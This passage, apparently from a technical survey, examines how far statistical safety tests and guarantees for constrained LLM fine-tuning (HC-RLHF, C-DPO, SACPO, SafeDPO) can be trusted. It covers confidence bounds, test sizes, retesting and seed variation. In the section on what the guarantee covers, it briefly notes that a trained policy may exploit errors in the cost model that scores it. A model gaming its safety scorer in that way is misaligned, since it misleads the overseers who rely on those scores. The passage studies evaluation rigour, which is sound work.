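If none of $n$ independent trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, because a failure rate that high would produce no failures only 5% of the time. For 30 trials the bound is 9.5%, so the result barely supports a failure rate below the promised 10% and is compatible with a failure in one run out of eleven. The bound also assumes the trials are independent, but all the training sets came from resampling the same data.

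All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so HC-RLHF would have returned the same models without it. The experiment is evidence that the training produces models within the limit, but since no candidate exceeded the limit, it doesn't show whether the test would reject one that did.

The training probably passes so reliably because it aims well below the limit. During training, HC-RLHF requires

$$\hat\mu+K\hat s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

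where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs and $B$ is the batch size. If $B$ is the 128 responses that the four processors handled at each step, and $m$ is 4,000, then $K$ is about 0.5. The policy's average cost must be half a standard deviation below the limit in training, but the final test asks for only about 0.02 standard deviations.

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples, 4,000 test examples and five cost limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate. Safe RLHF aims for the limit itself, so it could exceed the limit by chance. HC-RLHF's training margin could explain its better results even without the test.

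GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses, though the experimental details list the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge. The first comparison used 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF project, and the others used 100 test prompts.

| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, red-team prompts | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
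| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, red-team prompts | 34.9% | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF has more wins than losses in every row. Excluding ties, two equally good models would produce a harmlessness gap this large about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The evidence for greater helpfulness is stronger, with gaps that equally good models would produce less than 1% of the time. This is surprising because the method's main novelty is a stricter safety constraint.

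### What the guarantee covers

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the cost model's scores. The same cost model guides training, so the policy may have learned to exploit its errors. The upper confidence bound doesn't account for this, and with 4,000 responses, the sampling error it does cover is tiny by comparison.

The limits are also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the loss term that uses safe/unsafe labels to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. They report that the cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe, but that result depends on a cutoff of zero that wasn't set using safety labels. A limit of −12 is stricter than a limit of 0, but neither corresponds to a known level of harm.

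Finally, the guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues say that the guarantee can weaken if that distribution changes.

Human labels would solve the first two problems. If people mark each held-out response safe or unsafe, the same design can test whether the violation rate is below a limit, and the guarantee then applies to human judgments. The difficulty is that the test needs many labels.

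### Sample sizes for rare violations

For yes-or-no labels, the standard upper bound on the violation rate is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. If $k$ of $n$ independent responses are violations, the bound is the rate $u$ at which a sample of $n$ would contain $k$ or fewer violations only 5% of the time. When $k=0$, this is the formula used for the 30 trials, which is about $3/n$ for large $n$.

SACPO's safety test used 83 red-team prompts. Even if people had labelled all 83 responses safe, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate for such prompts would be about 3.5%. The table shows how many responses a test needs for this bound to fall below a given limit. Its last column is rounded except in the first row.

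| Violations found | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,740 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,510 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,960 |

The first row is the smallest test that can pass a model, but it is a poor choice for most models. A model with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, would get through 299 responses without a violation only 22% of the time. A test with 2,000 responses can allow up to 12 violations, which raises that model's chance of passing to about 79%. A developer should therefore choose the sample size based on the model's likely violation rate as well as the limit.

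Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies these calculations to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the violation rate. That is enough for a limit of 1% but not 0.1%, since a model with a violation rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes far more data than testing one against a limit. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

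All these figures assume independent responses. If a policy answers 600 prompts five times each without a violation, the bound is between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on how alike the answers to each prompt are. Prompts written from the same template cause a similar problem.

Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response in five attempts. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the violation rate per response.

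The labeller's mistakes also carry over into the bound. GPT-4 labelled none of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, which would imply an upper bound of 0.37% on the unsafe rate, far below the 5.7% found with human labels.

### Testing again on the same prompts

When a model fails, the obvious next step is to revise it and run the test again. This weakens the guarantee in two ways.

The first is that, as with C-DPO's checkpoints, every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten models just over the limit each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. Revisions of one model tend to make similar errors on the same prompts, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 10%. Using new prompts each time doesn't help with this, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass by luck.

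The second is that the developer learns from the held-out set. If they read the violations and add those prompts to the training data, the new model may refuse those requests but be no safer on others. The held-out average is then no longer unbiased, and the calculated bound can be far too low even on the first retest.

Dividing $\delta$ among the attempts solves the first problem. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) does this for a shortlist of release rules that share one validation sample, and the same arithmetic works for models. If a developer tests up to ten candidates with a total error chance of 5%, each candidate gets 0.5%. For a limit of 1%, a candidate then needs 528 clean responses instead of 299, a modest increase for nine extra attempts. The guarantee still holds if the developer trains each new candidate after learning that the last one failed, as long as the developer learns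 nothing else from the test. A developer who has looked at the individual responses also needs new prompts.

For models trained with different multipliers, a less demanding option is *fixed-sequence testing*, which Haroon and Fleming use to choose a cutoff for safe training data. A developer could order the models in advance from the largest $\lambda$ to the smallest, test each at the full $\delta$, stop at the first failure, and keep the last model that passed. The first model in the order that is over the limit has at most a probability of $\delta$ of passing, and if it fails, the developer never tests the rest. The probability of passing any model that is over the limit is therefore at most $\delta$. This would suit SACPO, which already produces a series of models from cautious to helpful.

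Adding responses until a model passes causes the same problem as retesting. Suppose a tester who allows a violation rate of up to 5% passes a model if its first 59 responses are clean, extends the sample to 93 if they aren't, and extends it again to 124 if there are still too many violations. Each check uses a valid 95% bound, but a model with a violation rate of exactly 5% has a 9% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement-learning policies, recommends collecting more samples only while a pass still seems feasible. Rejecting a model early doesn't make a false pass more likely, but passing a model early requires a bound designed for repeated checks, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for a similar audit.

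A developer who wants an unbiased figure for the chosen model needs a third set of prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) splits its data into three parts, one for generating candidates, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one for the final evaluation.

### Guarantees for offline training

The three recent methods below add finite-sample guarantees to offline training, but none tests a finished language model's safety cost as HC-RLHF does. Two use *conformal* methods, which set a threshold from held-out examples so that a new example of the same kind will behave as required, either with a chosen probability or on average.

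The guarantee in *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the furthest from a safety test. The method uses held-out preference labels to find a range of plausible reward differences between candidate responses, then runs a cautious version of DPO over that range. If the preference model is right, the range contains the true differences with a stated probability. The method could make training less sensitive to noisy labels, but its guarantee doesn't cover whether the trained policy's responses meet a safety constraint.

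Haroon and Fleming certify the training data. Their method uses safety comparisons to learn a score for recorded runs of a simulated robot, then uses 200 safe/unsafe labels to choose a cutoff for selecting runs. With $\delta=0.1$, at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, and the method reports a refusal if no cutoff meets that limit. It certified a selection on four of 15 tasks, and the policies trained on those four selections all stayed within their cost budgets. Haroon and Fleming note that they certify only the data and measure the policy without certifying it. This distinction would matter even more for DPO, which can move probability to responses that are in no stored pair.

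Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do control the policy itself. They start from a policy $\pi_0$ that already meets the safety limit and an optimized policy $\pi$ that may not, and combine them:

$$\pi_c(y|x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(y|x),\;c\,\pi_0(y|x)\big)$$

A larger cap $c$ lets the combined policy move further from the safe policy and closer to the optimized one. The method reweights labelled responses from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each cap. It raises the cap until the estimate, plus an allowance for the unseen next response, would exceed the limit. The combined policy then generates responses by drawing proposals from one of the two policies and rejecting some of them.

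One experiment used DPO to train a language model with 14 million parameters to improve synthetic sequences of 32 symbols. Without the cap, over 80% of the model's outputs eventually broke the rules for a valid sequence. With the cap, the method kept that rate under control, and moderate limits led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

This guarantee is weaker than HC-RLHF's in one respect, because it holds only on average over calibration samples. A procedure that returns a policy with a violation rate of 0.5% in half its runs and 1.5% in the other half meets a 1% limit on average, even though half the policies exceed it. A Seldonian test with $\delta=0.1$ caps the probability of returning a policy that exceeds the limit at 10%.

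The need for a safe starting policy is a bigger obstacle. In offline safety training, the reference policy is usually the supervised model, which violates the limit. A developer could instead use a very cautious model as $\pi_0$, such as one trained only for harmlessness, and a more helpful model as $\pi$. But the probabilities that two policies assign to a long response can easily differ by a factor of hundreds, so a cap low enough to meet the limit might leave little of the more helpful model's behaviour.

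## Repeated training runs and different seeds

A held-out test checks one finished model, which is enough for a developer who plans to release only that model. To claim that a training method satisfies its constraint, researchers have to train several models and test each one, because another run of the same method will produce different weights, possibly with a different expected cost.

Papers often go from showing that one trained model met its safety limit to claiming that the training method reliably produces models that do. Liu and colleagues write that their evaluations show C-DPO provides a "strong safety guarantee", but they tested only one model at each of two values of λ. If a method is run once and the resulting model complies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would violate the limit is 95%.

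### Sources of variation

Several things can change a measured safety score:

- **Training seed.** It determines the starting values of any newly added weights and which parts of the network training switches off at random.
- **Training data.** Runs can see the same pairs in a different order, or use a different sample of pairs.
- **Test prompts.** Another sample may contain more requests that the model handles badly.
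- **Sampled responses.** The same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.
- **Judge.** A model judge can give the same response different scores.

Suppose a developer trains $R$ models and tests each on its own $m$ prompts, with $k$ responses per prompt. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the overall average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{Rm}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{Rmk}$$

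A measured violation rate varies with three things: the training run (its seed and data), the choice of test prompts, and the randomness in sampling and judging each response. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the third source of variation. Using more prompts reduces the second and third, but only more training runs reduce the first. None of these reduces the bias from a judge that is consistently too lenient.

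The cost of responses from C-DPO's preferred model had a spread of 16.70. The table assumes that half of that variance comes from differences between prompts, and that the true average cost varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1. The second figure is invented, since nobody has measured the variation between runs for C-DPO.

| Design | Responses scored | Standard error for the method | Standard error for one checkpoint |
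|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 2,000 prompts, 5 responses each | 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| 1 run, 2,000 prompts, 50 responses each | 100,000 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| 1 run, 20,000 prompts, 5 responses each | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 runs, 400 prompts per run, 5 responses each | 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Scoring ten times as many responses barely improves the estimate for the method, but training five models halves the error with no extra scoring. For a developer who will release one checkpoint, the variation between runs isn't an error, and the scoring budget is best used to test that checkpoint on more prompts.

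### What the offline papers repeated

The papers on offline constrained training report several kinds of repetition, but none reports how much results vary when a model is retrained with the same settings.

| Method | What the researchers repeated or resampled | What the reported spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | five responses to each prompt, with one seed throughout | differences between responses |
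| SACPO | GPT-4's grading of each response, three times | the judge's inconsistency |
| MoCAN | existing scores, resampled 1,000 times | sampling error for one trained model per margin |
| Primal-Dual DPO | nothing, in the main results | no spread given |
| SafeDPO | nothing, in the main results | no spread given |

Liu and colleagues set the seed to 42 for all training and testing so that others could reproduce the results. A fixed seed helps with that, but doesn't show whether a different seed would produce a model within the limit. They also say the large spread in cost indicates "instability of model-generated responses", but it might equally come from differences between prompts. Retraining could give almost the same average cost every time even if individual responses ranged from very safe to very harmful.

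For SACPO, Wachi and colleagues repeated only GPT-4's grading, so the small standard deviations in the table of win rates don't measure how much the results would vary with retraining. The table's caption is easy to misread because it says that the means and standard deviations are "across three random seeds", which could suggest three trained models.

One row also shows that the judge isn't always consistent. For a model trained for safety first and then for helpfulness, with the weakest restraint in the second step, the safety win rate was 69.6% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. No other safety win rate in the table had a standard deviation above 1.2 points. The 7.4 might be a misprint, but if it is correct, a single grading of that model could easily have been off by seven points.

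Compute time is a weak reason to train only once at this scale. Wachi and colleagues report that each of SACPO's two steps takes about an hour on a workstation with eight A100 graphics processors, so five complete runs would take about ten hours. Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version of Primal-Dual DPO needs less than an hour of further training once the model with λ = 2 has been trained. Repeating only that last stage would be quick, but it would leave out any variation from the earlier stages.

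### Indirect evidence about retraining

Although the papers don't repeat identical runs, some of their other comparisons give a rough idea of how much results might vary.

SafeDPO provides the most reassuring evidence. Kim and colleagues trained it on five starting models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using the same hyperparameters. The average costs ranged from −6.44 to −5.57, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If we treat these models as five draws from the method's possible results, the 95% upper bound on its average cost is about −5.7. SafeDPO would clearly not need a lucky run to meet an average-cost limit of zero, at least as the unified cost model scores the responses.

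The share of responses above zero varied more relative to any likely limit. Its standard deviation across the five models was 0.9 percentage points. With about 800 responses per model, sampling alone would produce roughly 0.6 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.65 points for real differences between the models. Some of that must come from their different sizes and families, so the effect of the seed alone is probably smaller. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but even half a point of variation would matter for a limit of 3%.

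SACPO provides a different kind of near-repetition. In theory, the order of the two training steps doesn't matter. Training for helpfulness with a restraint of 0.1 and then for safety with a restraint of 0.01 has the same ideal result as doing these steps in reverse. Wachi and colleagues trained both versions:

| Order of training | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then safety | 62.7% | 79.3% |
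| Safety, then helpfulness | 67.2% | 80.7% |

The results table lists the second model's restraint as 0.05, but that value appears twice, and according to the list of settings one of them should be 0.1. The safety win rates differ by about one prompt out of 83. The helpfulness win rates differ by 4.5 points, about one standard error with 129 prompts. This is encouraging, but a single pair can't rule out occasional bad runs.

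Another SACPO model may have been such a run. It was trained for safety first, then with more weight on helpfulness in the second step than any other model trained in that order. Yet its helpfulness win rate was only 42.8%, so GPT-4 preferred the supervised model's responses more often than not. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network may represent the ideal policy poorly or that the optimization may have gone wrong, and leave the question open. Training the model again with two or three other seeds would help answer it. If every run did badly, the setting would be at fault, but a single bad run would more likely be due to the seed.

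Primal-Dual DPO gives the most worrying hint of how much results can vary between runs. If raising its cost limit by only 0.005 made no difference, Du and colleagues in effect ran the same procedure twice and got average costs 1.49 apart. That gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.05. An estimate from one pair is extremely rough, and sampling error accounts for some of the difference. But if the standard deviation is near 1, a single run is poor evidence of whether a method meets the limit when its average cost is within a unit or two of it.

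### Noisy evaluations and the multiplier

Noise can also enter during training, when a method adjusts λ using measurements of the current policy's cost. Wachi and colleagues keep λ fixed during training partly because they expect this noise to make repeated updates unstable.

C-DPO's update rule makes it possible to estimate how serious the problem is:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\alpha\,(\hat C_t-C_{\text{limit}})$$

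Here $\hat C_t$ is the measured average cost in round $t$, and Liu and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.04. If a measurement is too high, λ rises and the next policy is too cautious. That policy's lower cost then brings λ back down, but the error in the next measurement also affects λ.

Suppose that raising λ by one unit lowers the expected cost by $\kappa$, and that each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After many rounds, the policy's true expected cost varies around the limit with a standard deviation of

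$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\kappa}{2-\alpha\kappa}}$$

The test results for different values of λ suggest that $\kappa$ is between about 15 and 33. If the measurement error is 0.53, the larger of the two estimates for C-DPO's checks, the true cost would vary by about 0.3 to 0.7 from round to round. The preferred model met the limit by a similar margin, 0.58.

So the noise is large enough to matter, but the updates should remain stable. They would become unstable if $\alpha\kappa$ exceeded 2, which at the steeper slope would take a step size of about 0.06, not far above the one C-DPO used. Cutting the step size to 0.01 would reduce the variation to about 0.15 to 0.25, but λ would need more rounds to reach the right value, and each round involves training. Random differences between rounds of training would add to all these estimates of the variation.

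SACPO's comparison of separately trained models still relies on noisy evaluations, but an error in one evaluation can't affect the next model. The safety win rates of P-SACPO's weight-averaged models rise smoothly from 54.5% to 65.1% to 76.8% as the safety-trained model's share increases. All three averaged models come from the same two training runs, so the smooth rise isn't evidence that retraining would give similar results.

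### Sampling temperature

Changing the sampling temperature changes the policy without retraining, so it can also change a model's safety score. At temperature $T$, the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

In an invented example, one token decides whether the model refuses or complies with a harmful request. At a temperature of 1, the model complies 5% of the time with nine-tenths of the requests and 60% of the time with the rest.

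| Temperature | Compliance with most requests | Compliance with the rest | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 69.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| 1.5 | 12.3% | 56.7% | 16.8% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, which reduces violations when it usually refuses but increases them when it usually complies. With a limit of 8%, this model passes only at a temperature of 0.5. At zero, it would also give the same response to a prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences in the computation, so asking each question five times would add almost no information. The lack of variation also wouldn't show how users fare at another temperature. A developer should test at the temperature users will get, or at each one if users can choose.

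### Five runs of one method

Suppose researchers train a model five times with different seeds and measure each model's average cost so precisely that the testing error is negligible. The cost limit is zero.

| Run | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | yes |
| 2 | −1.4 | yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | yes |
| 4 | +0.6 | no |
| 5 | −0.9 | yes |

The average over the runs is −0.82, comfortably below zero. The standard deviation is 1.03, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the method's mean cost is

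$$-0.82+2.132\times\frac{1.03}{\sqrt5}\approx+0.17$$

where 2.132 comes from Student's t-distribution for five observations. The runs therefore don't establish that even the method's mean is within the limit.

If further runs had the same mean and standard deviation, seven runs in total would be enough to bring this bound below zero. But the extra runs wouldn't make the method more likely to produce a compliant model. If the runs' costs follow a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, about 21% of future runs will violate the limit, however many runs the researchers use to estimate the mean. A very safe run can offset a harmful one in the average, so someone who plans to train and release a single model needs to know the share of runs that comply.

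Five training runs are too few to estimate precisely what share of runs violate the safety limit. If one of the five violates it, the 95% upper bound on that share is 66%. To show with the same confidence that at least 80% of runs comply, researchers would need 14 runs without a violation. For 90%, they would need 29, about as many as the 30 trials of HC-RLHF. Fewer runs are enough if every result is well within the limit and the researchers assume that results are normally distributed.

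A method that tunes the cost to exactly the limit will have a poor compliance rate even if its results hardly vary. If the runs' true costs are spread evenly around zero, half of them violate a limit of zero, whether the standard deviation is 2 or 0.02. C-DPO could have this problem because it adjusts λ to bring the cost close to the limit. The violations might be tiny, so researchers should report their size as well as their number.

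Reporting only the best run hides most of the variation between runs. In the example, a paper that reported only run 1 would give an average cost of −2.1 and would not show that another run exceeded the limit. If a method's true costs had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five runs would still average about −1.16. Reporting only the most helpful run could instead make the method look less safe than it is, because that run may well be the one that exceeds the limit.

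A developer can still release the checkpoint from run 1. Its low cost is real if the cost is also low on fresh prompts, and the failure of run 4 doesn't make it less safe. But anyone who wants to use the method needs the results of all five runs and the rule the researchers used to choose among them.
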